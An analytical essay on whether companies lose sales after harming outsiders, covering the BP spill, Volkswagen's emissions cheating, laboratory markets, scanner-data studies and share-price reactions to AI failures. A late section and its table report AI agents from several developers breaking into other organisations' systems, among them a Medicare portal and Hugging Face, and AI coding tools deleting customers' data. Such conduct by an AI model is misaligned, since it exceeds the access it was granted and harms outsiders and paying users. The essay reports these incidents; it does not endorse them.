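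This loss was small next to BP's legal bill. Americans buy roughly 140 billion gallons of petrol a year. If BP stations sold a tenth of it, five months of lower prices and sales would have cost about $100 million. A tenth is probably too high, since BP's average share of stations was 11% in the areas studied and the brand was weaker in the West. In 2012 BP agreed to pay $4 billion, about 40 times as much, to settle the federal criminal case, and that sum does not cover the clean-up or the civil claims.

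Much of the $100 million loss fell on small businesses that had nothing to do with the rig, because independent dealers own or lease most American petrol stations and sign long contracts to sell one brand. Dealers could pass the loss back to BP by changing brands when their contracts allowed. Barrage and colleagues found that BP's share of stations fell by about 0.7 percentage points, or 6% of its average share, in places where it had advertised little before the spill, but found no decline where it had advertised more.

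BP's "Beyond Petroleum" advertising campaign ran from 2000 to 2008 and presented the company as environmentally responsible. By 2008 a third of people in one survey thought of BP as a green brand. Barrage and colleagues found that after the spill, prices fell less where BP had advertised more, and that this effect was stronger in areas with many hybrid cars and environmental donors. This is the opposite of what one might expect if drivers who had seen more of the advertisements felt more deceived.

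BP may have advertised most where people already liked it, so Barrage and colleagues used the number of elections in each area to estimate the effect of its advertising. Political campaigns leave less advertising space for oil companies, and election dates are unrelated to what drivers think of BP. By this method, an extra $3.6 million of advertising in an area reduced the fall in price by 1.44 cents, more than the entire average fall. The advertising did not detectably protect fuel-card sales, which is odd if it made drivers more forgiving.

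Barrage and colleagues suspect that the campaign led people to blame the spill on bad luck, though a national commission later traced it to identifiable mistakes by BP and its contractors. If their suspicion is right, a company can protect itself against moral disapproval more cheaply by advertising than by drilling more safely. Flammer's finding that a good environmental record softens the effect of bad news may have a similar explanation, since outsiders find it hard to tell a good record from good advertising.

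Heflin and Wallace (2017), in *The BP Oil Spill*, found that among other oil and gas companies drilling in American waters, those that had disclosed more about their environmental practices lost less share value after the spill. Drivers had no reason to punish these companies. The most likely explanation is that investors expected stricter rules for the whole industry, and thought that companies already disclosing more would find them easier to meet.

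### Volkswagen: cheated buyers and dirty air

In September 2015 the EPA announced that Volkswagen had fitted its diesel cars with software that cheated emissions tests. On the road, the cars polluted far more than the law allowed. This harmed both the buyers, who had paid for a clean car, and the public, who breathed the exhaust. Demand could therefore have fallen for several reasons at once. Used-car prices help to separate them, because the scandal affected some Volkswagens and not others.

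Buyers of used Volkswagen diesels had a selfish reason to pay less. Engineers expected the cars to run terribly after Volkswagen repaired them, according to a commentary in Auto Remarketing's *VW scandal & the used-car market*. Buyers of petrol Volkswagens didn't have this worry, so if petrol models also lost value, the cause was more likely anger at the company or doubt about its honesty in general.

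Real Car Tips' *Volkswagen Diesel Prices Down 16%* (November 2015) reported Kelley Blue Book figures showing that auction prices had dropped by almost 16% for Volkswagen diesels and 2.9% for petrol Volkswagens. If the whole petrol decline came from distrust of the brand, that distrust would explain less than a fifth of the diesel decline. Even that share may be too high, because used cars lose value every month anyway. A Kelley spokeswoman said in Fleet Management Weekly's *VW emissions scandal pummels prices of used diesel cars* that the scandal had not affected petrol models so far.

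Sellers' asking prices moved less than auction prices. According to *VW's Used-Car Prices Down in Wake of Diesel Crisis*, an article on the sales site Cars.com, only the diesel versions of the Golf and the Jetta SportWagen consistently fell further in price than their petrol equivalents. Private owners may have been slow to accept that their cars were worth less.

Most of the diesel discount therefore came from some mix of fear of a worse car and concern about pollution. *The Impact of Environmental Fraud on the Used Car Market* (Ater and Yoseph, 2022) found that in Israel the resale price of the affected cars fell by 6% and the number of sales by 18%. If pollution were the main concern, sales should have risen, as owners who cared about the environment sold to people who cared less. The fall suggests that buyers didn't trust sellers. When buyers can't tell a good car from a bad one, they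 offer a low price, and owners of good cars would rather keep them. Ater and Yoseph suggest this explanation, along with a general drop in what buyers were willing to pay. The decline was concentrated among private sellers, whom buyers probably find harder to trust than dealers.

Some owners may also have held on to their cars to wait for compensation. Auto Remarketing's *Study shows VW diesel owners to be compensated 'handsomely'* reports figures from the car-search company Autolist on a $14.7 billion settlement in the United States. Owners would receive between $5,100 and $10,000 each, although their cars had lost an average of $2,017 in value. By then, prices of affected cars were 4.8% below the expected level, compared with 7.4% below in March. The prospect of a payment makes a car worth more, so the recovery need not mean that buyers had forgiven Volkswagen.

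British buyers seem to have been less concerned. What Car?'s *VW, Seat, Skoda and Audi models retain resale values despite dieselgate scandal* reports a survey, taken a year after the scandal, in which 59% of motorists said they were as likely as before to buy one of the group's brands. What people say they would buy is weak evidence, but the article also reports that resale values had held up.

### Lost sales at companies that had not been caught

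The largest estimate of lost trade concerns Volkswagen's competitors. Bachmann, Ehrlich and colleagues (2019), in *Firms and Collective Reputation*, estimate that the scandal lowered what American buyers were willing to pay for other German makers' cars by an average of $2,057, and cut those makers' annual sales by 34.6%. Internet searches and the tone of Twitter messages supported their view that the reputation of German cars in general had suffered.

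In an earlier version, Bachmann and colleagues estimated that BMW, Mercedes-Benz and Smart lost sales of about 105,000 cars, worth $5.2 billion. That would be 34.6% of annual sales only if the three brands together normally sold about 300,000 cars a year in the United States, but BMW alone sold more than that in 2015. Unless the two versions cover quite different periods, the estimated size of the effect depends heavily on the method. I trust the direction of the result much more than either estimate of its size.

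They attribute most of the earlier figure to lost reputation. A smaller part came from buyers who avoided diesel altogether, and some former Volkswagen customers offset part of the loss by moving to the other German brands. Buyers who left diesel may have cared about the air, or they may have expected stricter rules and poor resale values. The motive behind the reputational loss is easier to interpret. Volkswagen had not harmed BMW's customers, but those customers could reasonably wonder whether BMW cheated too. They were protecting themselves, and they treated the harm as evidence about the entire industry.

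These results also make Volkswagen's penalty harder to measure. Comparing its sales with BMW's understates the damage, because the scandal hurt both companies. Used-car prices don't measure Volkswagen's loss either, because when a used diesel loses $2,000 in value, the loss falls on its owner. Volkswagen loses money only to the extent that it still owns the car, has to compensate the owner, or has to charge less for new cars.

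### What three famous cases can establish

The table sets out how far the losses can be divided:

| | DuPont | BP | Volkswagen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who was harmed | Neighbours | The Gulf coast | Buyers and the public |
| Legal costs | About $1.14bn by 2017 | $4bn for the criminal case, plus clean-up and civil claims | $14.7bn for one US settlement, plus other cases |
| Lost trade | No estimate | Very roughly $100m at the pump, partly borne by dealers | Lower used-car prices; large losses at other German makers |
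| Not measured | Customers who left, if any | BP's own share of the lost trade | Volkswagen's own lost sales |

Legal costs are the best-documented part of each case, but the table lists only some of what BP and Volkswagen paid, so it can't show which company paid most. Even complete totals wouldn't show whether companies lose more by cheating customers than by harming strangers, because the cases differ in many other ways that could affect the losses. Volkswagen lied to regulators, DuPont kept quiet, and BP was careless in public view. Drivers can also switch petrol brands easily, while a car owner may not buy another car for years.

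Because the BP study uses data from thousands of stations, its estimates of how far BP stations differed from others after the spill look precise. But the study covers only one spill, so it can't show how drivers would react to the next one. The Volkswagen studies have the same limitation, since their thousands of car sales all relate to a single scandal.

Researchers also chose these cases because they were extreme. If concern for strangers grows with the harm, drivers' response to the BP spill is probably close to the strongest an ordinary polluter would face. Sales fell 4% after one of the worst spills on record, which suggests that a minor spill would barely reduce fuel sales. But BP had spent years building goodwill, and a company without it might lose more.

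Shapira and Zingales chose DuPont because theories of deterrence imply that an old, respected company should be among the least likely to poison its neighbours, so a failure there is more informative than one at an obscure firm. But they could study it only because a lawsuit had made the documents public. Companies whose pollution never came to light faced no penalty, so the known cases probably overstate how often polluters are penalised.

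The BP results alone are enough to reject the idea that customers never punish companies for harming outsiders. To find out how much customers punish such harm, and whether they would punish harm that did not dominate the news for months, researchers need many comparable cases or experiments that vary who is harmed.

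## Experiments and sales data on how customers respond to harm done to others

Share prices reflect how investors expect customers to respond to a scandal. Economists can also study customers directly, using laboratory markets and sales recorded by supermarket checkout scanners. In the laboratory, they can set who is harmed and how much a buyer must pay to prevent it.

### Laboratory markets with a bystander

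Bartling, Weber and Yao (2015), in *Do Markets Erode Social Responsibility?*, set up a market with buyers, sellers and bystanders, who don't trade but can lose money because of others' trades. Sellers can offer either of two products, which are worth the same to the buyer. The harmful product reduces a bystander's earnings, while the responsible one hurts nobody but costs more to make.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the harmful and responsible products are each worth $5 to the buyer. The harmful one costs nothing to make and takes $6 from the bystander, and the responsible one costs $1 to make. If competition pushes both prices down to cost, the buyer saves $1 by choosing the harmful product. She gets the same product either way, so her avoidable exposure is zero. Taken strictly, the counterparty theory predicts that she will always buy the harmful product and that the responsible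 one will disappear.

In Bartling and colleagues' first study, run in Switzerland, many buyers and sellers went on trading the responsible product, and buyers paid more for it. This generally held when the researchers increased competition among sellers or limited what buyers knew about the products. Identical markets in China produced much less responsible trade.

Bartling, Valero and colleagues (2022) later repeated the comparison in *Public Discourse and Socially Responsible Market Behavior*. The responsible product again did worse in China than in Switzerland, where it had about half of the market. The rules of the experiment included the harm, so limited attention cannot easily explain why the other half of the Swiss market went to the harmful product. Those buyers and sellers apparently knew that their trade would harm a bystander and went ahead.

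FORRT's *Do Markets Erode Social Responsibility?*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists a 2019 experiment by Bartling and co-authors that replicated the original result. It also tested whether people care less about harm when it is a small loss spread over many people than when it falls on a single victim. Spreading the harm changed behaviour only slightly. But the victims were participants in the same experiment, so the result may not apply to people the buyer will never meet.

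The market share of the responsible product also leaves out people who refuse to trade at all. *Where to Look for the Morals in Markets?* describes an experiment in which some markets harmed third parties and others did not. Moral concern reduced the volume of trade in the harmful markets, while its effect on prices depended on how the market was organised. A company whose customers responded this way would lose sales without any rival gaining them.

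Buyers can also show concern for the seller's workers. In *Do Legal Standards Affect Ethical Concerns of Consumers?*, Danz, Engelmann and Kübler (2012) let firms set prices and wages, while workers could only accept what they were paid. Consumers showed considerable concern for fairness, buying from the firm with the higher price and wage. They also tended to split their purchases equally between the firms, which is an easy way to feel fair without looking closely at what either firm does.

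Buyers have less reason to avoid harmful products in actual markets than in the laboratory, where a buyer who refuses one can usually see what she has prevented. Kaufmann, Andre and Kőszegi (2024), in *Understanding Markets with Socially Responsible Consumers*, use a theoretical model to show why. In a large market, if one person buys less of a polluting product, its price falls a little and other people buy more. If she gives up 100 gallons of petrol and the lower price leads others to buy 50 more, she prevents only half of the pollution she intended to prevent. Even consumers who count the entire harm to others as their own will therefore buy too much, because each correctly expects other people's purchases to offset part of what she gives up.

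### Eight minutes of discussion

Bartling, Valero and colleagues mainly tested whether public debate makes buyers more responsible. They ran three studies with 2,457 participants in 187 markets, and participants in some markets could talk in an online chat for eight minutes. When participants talked before learning whether they would be buyers, sellers or bystanders, the responsible product took almost the whole Swiss market. Its share rose by roughly 50 percentage points in both Switzerland and China.

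The effect was nearly as large when participants already knew their roles, and even when the bystanders could not join the chat. In the second study, the harmful product instead reduced donations to a charity that pays farmers in poor countries to plant trees. Discussion helped about as much as before, even when participants had already traded the harmful product for several rounds.

The third study was the exception. When participants could skip the discussion or leave early, the responsible share was no higher than without any discussion, although most people took part. Bartling and colleagues argue that discussion worked by convincing people that others would also buy responsibly, and participants encountered the fewest arguments for doing so when discussion was optional.

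Customers of a real company can ignore any debate about it, so the optional version probably comes closest to ordinary life. The University of Zurich press release *Socially Responsible Behavior* adds that the experiments left out differences in nationality and income, which may make agreement harder to sustain. However, Bartling and colleagues cite evidence that people who choose responsibly in the laboratory are also willing to pay more for responsible products outside it. The experiments may overstate how many people will act on a preference for responsible products, but the preference itself seems real.

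### Brand sales after bad news

*Consumer Responses to the Revelation of Corporate Social Irresponsibility* (Christensen, De George and colleagues, 2023) tested whether American shoppers act on this preference. It used weekly brand sales and reports of corporate misconduct collected by the company RepRisk. The study covered 2,439 events from 2012 to 2019, all involving social misconduct, such as human rights abuses, that RepRisk rated severe or very severe. Sales did not change consistently after these events.

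The researchers then narrowed the list to the 402 events with strongly negative coverage, and then to the 76 that also received unusually heavy coverage. After those 76, the brand's weekly sales fell by 5.8% for four weeks, a loss of about 0.45% of a year's sales. The researchers write on the CLS Blue Sky Blog that shoppers gave similar weight to abuses at home and abroad.

The 76 events make up only 3% of the sample, as Barnett's account of limited attention would predict. But newspapers probably give more space to worse misconduct, so the heavy coverage may partly reflect how serious the offence was.

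In *Consumer Reactions to Corporate ESG Performance*, Duan, Li and Michaely (2022) used GPS data to count visits to companies' stores. Visits fell significantly in the month after a negative environmental, social or governance (ESG) incident. The fall was larger in counties that vote Democratic and in counties with more young or highly educated residents.

The largest estimates come from *Do Consumers Care About ESG?* (Meier, Servaes and colleagues, 2026), which is based on scanner data from about 24,000 American shops between 2008 and 2019. Each additional negative story about a company's environmental or social conduct was associated with a fall of about 1.1% in a product's monthly sales over the next three months. Sales did not fall before the news, which makes it less likely that companies already in decline were attracting more bad press.

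They also found that when a product's maker had bad news, sales of the product dropped by about 10% relative to similar products whose makers had none in that month or the six before it. Sales stayed lower for six months. That would be about 5% of a year's sales, eleven times the loss Christensen and colleagues found for the most visible scandals.

Meier and colleagues attribute the difference between the two studies mostly to the companies sampled. The companies in their sample are large and listed in the United States, whereas the average firm in the other sample is small, private and foreign, and shoppers cannot punish a manufacturer they cannot connect to a product. Their sample also includes environmental news. These are good reasons to expect some difference, but two details suggest that 10% overestimates shoppers' moral reactions.

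Events that RepRisk rated severe had no larger effect on sales than the others. If shoppers were responding to the harm, worse harm should have reduced sales more. Shoppers may not distinguish a serious abuse from a minor one, but firms with frequent bad news may also differ from firms with none in ways that the matching did not account for.

Most of the smaller 1.1% decline also came from a fall of about 0.9% in the number of shops that sold the product, while sales per shop fell by only about 0.2%. Some shops may have stocked the product but had no buyers that month, and others may have stopped stocking it. Meier and colleagues argue that changes in supply cannot account for their results. The manufacturer loses sales in either case, so the decline is a reputational penalty, but it may reflect the decisions of a few retail buyers rather than thousands of shoppers acting on conscience.

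### Ratings, rivals and attention

Meier and colleagues also examined ratings of companies' environmental and social records. When a company's rating improved by a typical amount for that company, its sales in a given county and product category rose by about 5.8% the next year. Shoppers bought more units, while prices did not change significantly. These shoppers therefore chose the better-rated company at a similar price, which is easier than paying extra for it, as the laboratory buyers did.

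The result is less secure for a firm's total sales. With their usual controls, Meier and colleagues found a statistically significant link between total sales and ratings only when they also controlled for how many product categories and counties the firm sold in. They have a reasonable argument for doing so, since managers, not shoppers, decide whether a firm expands. But a manager estimating the cost of a scandal cares about total sales.

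Better ratings for diversity, employee relations and human rights were associated with higher sales. The environmental rating on its own had no significant effect, but environmental news did reduce sales. Shoppers may hear about a spill but are unlikely to know a company's emissions record.

Advertising seems to fill some of this gap. Sales responded to the strengths in a company's rating but not to the concerns, and the response to strengths was larger at companies that advertised more. Worse ratings reduced sales mainly when negative news coverage rose at the same time. Similarly, past advertising softened the fall in prices at BP stations. Companies can tell shoppers about their good deeds but have no reason to tell them about the harm they do, so journalists have to report it.

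Competition made shoppers more demanding. When the best-rated local rival improved its rating by a typical amount, a firm's sales fell by about 12%. The average rating of its rivals had a weaker effect, which disappeared under stricter controls. Shoppers who want to leave a company apparently need one clearly better alternative available locally.

Meier and colleagues used environmental and natural disasters to test whether attention alone changes what people buy. They studied sales in nearby counties, leaving out the county where each disaster happened. A hurricane or spill does not change a manufacturer's past conduct, but it may remind people nearby that such conduct matters. After a disaster, sales in nearby counties became more sensitive to companies' ratings, most strongly within 200 miles. The effect lasted for the first two quarters after the disaster and then reversed. It lasted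 longer in places whose residents had many friends in the affected area. Li and Michaely (2023), in *Consumers’ reaction to corporate ESG performance*, a later version of the store-visit study, used unusually hot weather in much the same way and concluded that the drop in visits was plausibly causal.

### Conscience or self-protection

Sales may have fallen in these cases because customers became suspicious of the company's products, not because they were concerned for outsiders. If so, sales should fall least for products that people can judge for themselves.

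Meier and colleagues looked separately at minimally processed goods such as fresh meat, milk, eggs and vegetables, whose quality shoppers can partly see or smell. Ratings had a larger effect for these goods than in their other tests. If shoppers were responding because they suspected poor quality, the effect should have been smaller. In the poster *Consumers Reactions to Corporate ESG Performance* (2022), Duan and colleagues also report little support for the idea that shoppers read incidents as signs of poor quality.

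Regional differences point the same way. In the supermarket data, ratings mattered about 7% more where the Democratic share of the vote was one standard deviation higher, and about 8% more where incomes were one standard deviation higher. Concern about product quality, such as spoiled milk, should not depend much on how people vote. The income difference may arise because paying to act on their concerns is a smaller sacrifice for richer shoppers, even if they care no more than poorer ones. In *The Causal Effect of Income Growth on Consumer Social Responsibility*, Bartling, Valero and Weber (2020) proposed laboratory markets to test whether a rise in income itself makes consumers more concerned about harm to others.

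Shoppers also protect themselves, and food recalls, which warn of a danger to the buyer, were associated with lower sales too. All this evidence comes from cheap goods that people buy often, and Meier and colleagues warn against applying it to sales between businesses. A company that has built its operations around a supplier cannot switch as easily as a shopper can choose another shampoo.

### What people say they will do

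In a 2020 survey by the consultancy Capgemini, cited by Meier and colleagues, 42% of consumers said they had made purchases because of environmental or social concerns, and another 37% said they might. Christensen and colleagues compare the 5.8% fall they found with surveys like this and conclude that consumers' stated values are a poor guide to their spending.

The two numbers measure different things. Someone who once chose fair-trade coffee can truthfully answer yes to the survey even if she ignores every scandal she reads about. The sales data cover one brand in one month, when many people who care will not have heard the news or needed the product. If 42% of customers cared, a third of those heard the news, and two-fifths of that group switched brands, sales would fall by about 5.6%.

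Boycotts and public campaigns are even harder to interpret because they can also attract customers. Conway and Boxell, whose work Meier and colleagues summarise, found that when a company took a stance on a social issue, the consumers who most agreed with it bought more. A dispute can therefore leave total sales almost unchanged even though many customers switch brands. This should matter less for ordinary pollution, which few people support, than for political disputes.

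### Analysts' forecasts

Krüger, Derrien and colleagues (2025), in *ESG News, Future Cash Flows, and Firm Value*, studied how professional analysts changed their forecasts of company earnings after negative ESG news. The analysts cut both their near-term and long-term forecasts, and they cut the long-term ones by more than they did after other kinds of bad news. They mostly expected lower sales, not higher costs. The cuts were large enough to explain most of the fall in firm value, and Krüger and colleagues conclude that the analysts were right to make them.

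This seems to contradict the pollution studies by Karpoff and colleagues, in which legal costs more than accounted for the loss. But ESG news also covers misconduct towards customers and shareholders, which the counterparty theory predicts will lose a company business. If most of the lost sales followed news of that kind, both results could be true. Separate forecasts for news of misconduct that harmed only outsiders would settle the question.

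Investors may also need experience with a company to judge how its customers will respond to bad news. Meier and colleagues found that the share-price reaction to bad news predicted later product sales, but only when investors had already seen similar news about the same firm. If so, an event study may miss lost sales after a company's first scandal.

### A rough weight on harm to others

In the illustrative model used earlier, a buyer puts a weight *a* on each dollar of harm to other people. In the invented laboratory market, a buyer who pays $1 more to save a bystander $6 has an *a* of at least one sixth. A cruder estimate of *a*, based on sales data, is the profit a company loses on its trade divided by the harm it did.

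Suppose a brand with $1 billion in annual sales keeps 40 cents of each dollar after the cost of the goods, and its misconduct did $100 million of harm. For BP, the rough estimate of lost trade at the pump is $100 million, and suppose the spill did $10 billion of harm.

| Evidence | Profit lost on trade | Assumed harm | Loss per dollar of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christensen and colleagues, 76 most visible events | $1.8m | $100m | 1.8 cents |
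| Meier and colleagues, matched products | $20m | $100m | 20 cents |
| BP stations, five months | $100m | $10bn | 1 cent |

A weight of one or two cents on the dollar seems the most reasonable guess, but it could easily be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction, because the harm figures are assumptions and nobody knows how much of the harm customers had heard about. The estimate also leaves out the 97% of severe events after which Christensen and colleagues found no consistent change in sales, for which the weight is too close to zero to measure.

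Even one cent is ten times the 0.001 used earlier. In that example, the buyer's concern for others would then lower what she would pay by $4 instead of 40 cents, as much as her fear for herself does. Since $4 exceeds the seller's $3 premium, moral concern alone could in principle keep a firm honest towards strangers. But the observed reactions fade within weeks or months, while Shapiro's model assumes that a cheated customer never comes back.

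Customers probably also put less weight on each dollar of harm as the total harm grows. BP's oil spill was far worse than a typical supermarket scandal, yet fuel-card sales fell by 4.2%, compared with 5.8% for the brands in the most visible scandals. Petrol and groceries differ in many ways, but customers can easily switch brands of both. The reaction evidently doesn't grow in proportion to the harm, so a company that risks a catastrophe would face a much weaker penalty per dollar of harm than these averages suggest.

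### Paying for safer AI

No published experiment seems to test whether people or businesses will pay more for an AI system because it is less dangerous to others. Two experiments from 2026 come close in method. In *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market* (2026), respondents chose six times between two hypothetical AI plans or neither. The plans differed in monthly price, whether humans reviewed conversations, whether the developer trained its models on them, and whether answers contained sponsored content. These features all affect the user, so the results can show how much people will pay to protect themselves, but not how much they will pay to protect others.

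*PRISM-X* (2026), a study of AI models tuned to individual users, used real purchases to measure what people would pay for an AI assistant. Participants talked to four assistants and stated the most they would pay for a week's subscription to each. The researchers then picked one assistant at random. Participants who had bid at least the cost of providing the service bought access at that cost, and those who had bid less got nothing. A participant's bid determined whether they bought the subscription but not what they paid, so they had no reason to misstate what it was worth to them.

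The same auction could measure concern for others if participants bid for two assistants that gave equally good answers, but only one developer had paid for stronger safeguards against misuse, such as an attack on a hospital's computers. The difference between the bids would show how much people who did not expect to be attacked valued the safeguards. Employers choose and pay for many AI subscriptions, so the researchers would also need to run the auction with the managers who sign the contracts.

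## What AI failures have cost the companies behind them

Until someone runs that auction, the best evidence on AI comes from companies whose systems have already done harm. Researchers have measured how share prices reacted to some of these failures. But OpenAI and Anthropic, two leading frontier developers (companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models), were not publicly traded when their worst incidents happened, so the evidence on them is mainly press reports about revenue and fundraising.

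### Share prices after AI failures

In *Are companies better off with AI?*, Song, Deng and Wang (2024) ran an event study of 120 AI service failures at listed companies. The failures reduced the companies' value. Share prices fell most after failures of accuracy, followed by safety, privacy and fairness.

That order roughly follows how much of the harm customers could avoid by leaving. A chatbot that gives wrong answers harms the people who use it, and they can go elsewhere. Safety failures can injure a customer or a passer-by. Leaked records usually belong to customers, but leaving doesn't undo the leak. Unfair systems often harm people the company has turned away, such as rejected job applicants, who may never have been customers. The counterparty theory would predict a similar ranking.

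However, investors also learn from an accuracy failure that the company's AI doesn't work, and they may stop expecting savings from it even if every customer stays. Fairness failures may rank last because the victims seldom find out or sue, in which case the difference would come from legal costs.

The ranking may also be imprecise. If the 120 events split evenly, each type has 30. If returns vary as much as they did for the British firms that harmed outsiders, a study of this size could reliably detect only gaps of nearly 3 percentage points or more between two types. Smaller gaps between neighbouring types could easily be due to chance.

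Song and colleagues also found that small companies lost more than large ones, as Armour and colleagues did in some versions of their British study. The recent failures Song and colleagues studied cost more than the older ones, which could mean that customers have become less forgiving, or just that companies now depend more on AI.

In an undergraduate thesis, *The Ethics of Biased Artificial Intelligence*, Chinchankar (2022) measured the share prices of ten large American technology companies on days when the press reported a case of biased AI. She found no consistent, statistically significant abnormal returns, and concludes that there is no evidence that market discipline can prevent biased AI. But event studies of companies this big can miss large losses. For a company worth $1 trillion whose shares typically move 1.5% a day for unrelated reasons, a loss of $5 billion is a third of an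 ordinary day's movement.

At the other extreme, *How artificial intelligence incidents affect banks and financial services firms?* (Durongkadej, Hu and Wang, 2024) reports an average abnormal return of −21% after AI incidents. That is eight times the average fall among the British firms that harmed customers or investors, and close to the 25% first-day fall after accounting fraud. The average covers only five American companies, so a single collapse could account for most of it. For example, the average would be the same if four companies lost 5% and one lost 85%.

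The five companies also had weaker cash flows and a higher risk of bankruptcy than firms without AI incidents. The incidents may have caused this, or companies already in trouble may take more risks with AI. The rest of the financial industry lost 0.13% over three days, which suggests that investors mostly blamed the companies and not the technology.

*When AI Fails, What Works?* (2026) reports that Air Canada had to refund a customer $482 and pay legal costs in a dispute over its chatbot, and that the case significantly weakened public trust in the airline. That loss of trust would be a reputational penalty in the sense used here only if passengers then booked fewer flights or paid less for them.

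The same paper mentions that Alphabet, Google's parent company, quickly lost more than $100 billion in market value at a time when critics questioned whether its AI was technically ready. The critics weren't claiming that the AI had hurt anyone. Investors probably feared that users would move to a better product. An AI developer can therefore lose a lot of market value without any misconduct, which makes the small reactions to actual harm, described below, more striking.

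### What investors and executives expect in advance

*The Social Risks of Generative AI* (Ceccarelli and Wang, 2026) examines whether investors worry about such failures before they happen. It uses the release of ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, which drew much more attention to both the promise and the dangers of generative AI. The study sorts listed American companies by their ESG scores from a month earlier, a rough measure of how well each company manages risks to people. From the day before the release to ten trading days after it, the lowest-scoring fifth had an average abnormal return of −2.9% and the highest-scoring fifth about +1.0%.

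Their model gives a reason to expect the worst-managed companies to lose most. The chance that a company suffers a serious AI failure is

$$p = p_0 + \eta\,z\,(1-s)^2$$

where *p*₀ is the risk it would face without AI, *z* is how heavily it uses AI, *s* is how well it manages social risks (from 0 to 1), and *η* sets the size of the effect. Suppose one company has an *s* of 0.2 and another an *s* of 0.6, and both use AI equally. The extra risk from AI is then four times as large at the first company.

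The results fit this pattern. Companies in the lowest fifth did 2.3 percentage points worse than those in the middle fifth, while differences among the others were small. The gap was larger among companies with high exposure to AI, and scores for data privacy and security mattered most. Similar differences appeared in November 2023, when OpenAI's board unexpectedly removed its chief executive, Sam Altman, a decision that press reports linked to disagreements about safety.

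Ceccarelli and Wang think the shares fell because investors wanted a higher return for bearing the risk of a disaster. After the release, insurance against a crash in the shares became relatively more expensive for low-scoring companies. Analysts' earnings forecasts did not change in line with the scores, which suggests that analysts did not expect customers to leave. Investors are counterparties, so a higher required return means worse terms for the company, though these investors imposed it before anything had gone wrong.

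Among companies with high exposure to AI, the lowest-scoring fifth later outperformed the highest-scoring fifth by about 55% in 2023 and 2024, or about 24% a year. Ceccarelli and Wang interpret this as compensation for the risk, but most of the gap must have another cause. If investors had required a return of 8% a year, and the price fell by 5% only because they now wanted more, the new required return would be about 8.4%.

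The study also excludes technology companies, because Ceccarelli and Wang wanted to measure the risks of using AI rather than developing it. Their findings apply to companies like a retailer or an insurer that uses a chatbot. The privacy failures that investors seem to have feared would mostly hurt such a company's own customers.

Shen (2026), in *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?*, sorted 7,787 *Wall Street Journal* articles by the type of AI risk they covered and tested whether shares more sensitive to each type of news earned different returns. The shares most sensitive to news about misinformation earned about half a percentage point more per month than the least sensitive, after standard adjustments. No other type of news had a reliable effect, including news about AI misuse and about social and environmental harm, whose victims are often outsiders.

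Even the misinformation result probably reflects politics. That news peaked mainly because of events such as the passage of the EU's AI Act and American executive orders, so Shen thinks investors were reacting to how clear AI policy had become. Campos Martins's *Measuring AI Driven Risk with Stock Prices* similarly found that the events that moved AI companies' shares together were takeovers, product launches and regulation. Both studies measure risks that many companies share, so they could miss a scandal that damaged only one.

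Company filings give some idea of which harms executives expect to be costly. US law requires listed companies to warn investors of risks that a reasonable investor would consider important. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) matched 1,901 AI incidents to the filings of the companies that built or used the systems, and checked whether each company had named that type of risk before the incident or soon after it.

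Companies named the type of risk in their filings for 67% of system failures, such as errors, breakdowns and security holes, but for 2% of incidents that damaged society more broadly, for example through disinformation. They omitted it for 41% of the incidents that harmed individuals or organisations, 53% of those that harmed groups, and 78% of those that harmed society. The same gap appears within individual companies. Microsoft named the risk in advance for 60% of its system failures and none of its incidents of broader social harm, and the results for Alphabet and Meta were similar.

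Tesla is the clearest example of a company disclosing risks to its own customers. It had already warned of the relevant risk in 93% of its incidents, which were mostly accidents involving its driver-assistance features. Scams are common, but company filings omitted the risk of fraud in 42% of the incidents involving them. People who lose money to fake advertisements on a social network are seldom the advertisers who are its customers.

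These results fit the counterparty theory but do not test it directly, because the category "individuals and organisations" includes both customers and strangers. In 85% of incidents before 2024 in which AI discriminated against groups or exposed them to toxic content, the company had not named the risk in its filings. The figure has since fallen to 3%. Many of these victims are not customers either. Allmendinger and colleagues suggest new regulation and the release of ChatGPT as explanations for the change, but cannot tell which mattered. Companies may also have started listing every AI risk they could think of.

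A company might also leave a harm that costs it money out of its disclosures because the amount is tiny relative to its size. Allmendinger and colleagues measured what companies disclosed, not what they lost. Their data also exclude private developers such as OpenAI, although only Alphabet has more recorded incidents than OpenAI among companies that file with the US regulator.

### Incidents in 2025 and 2026, by victim

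In several incidents in 2026, the victims had not chosen to deal with the developer. In June, OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) got into a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. In July, they broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. According to *Alphabet-Aktie steigt* ("Alphabet shares rise"), on the German financial site finanzen.net, the Hugging Face breach led Anthropic to review its own tests, which uncovered further intrusions. Meta then admitted that its AI had entered another company's systems, and in September Google confirmed that its Gemini model had entered three.

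Other failures hurt the product's own users. Families have sued chatbot makers over self-harm by users, and AI coding tools have deleted paying customers' data.

| Incident | Who was harmed | Known commercial effect |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents entered an Australian Medicare portal (June 2026) | Outsider: a public insurance scheme | None visible in reported revenue |
| OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face (July 2026) | Outsider: a platform for AI models | Reported revenue rose sharply afterwards |
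| Anthropic's models entered other organisations' systems | Outsiders | Unknown |
| Meta's AI entered another company's systems | Outsider | Unknown |
| Gemini entered three companies' systems (May 2026) | Outsiders, whom Google did not name | No fall in Alphabet's shares |
| People used xAI's Grok to make sexualised images | The people shown in the images | Unknown; possible fines |
| Self-harm by chatbot users | Users and their families | Lawsuits; lost subscribers unknown |
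| AI coding tools deleted customers' data | Paying customers | Lost customers unknown |

The table covers only incidents that received a lot of attention. The AI Incident Database (2026), a public collection of reported harms, added 148 incidents in May, June and July. Most of them probably cost the company involved so little that nobody thought to measure it.

Some victims in the table are hard to classify as customers or non-customers. Many victims of Grok's images may have accounts on the social network X, where people use Grok. But neither avoiding Grok nor closing an account would protect them, because someone else can upload the photograph. Their avoidable exposure is zero whether or not they are customers, and the person who asked for the image got what he wanted. The counterparty theory therefore predicts almost no loss of trade. Legal penalties may be larger, since Ofcom, the British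 media regulator, can fine an online service up to 10% of its worldwide revenue.

The line between customers and outsiders is also less clear when companies build AI into their own services. The Air Canada passenger was a customer of the airline but not of whoever supplied the chatbot's technology. A developer that sells mainly to other businesses may therefore have millions of users who cannot switch, because their bank or employer chose the system. The developer loses their business only if the bank or employer switches.

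### Alphabet's shares after the Gemini intrusions

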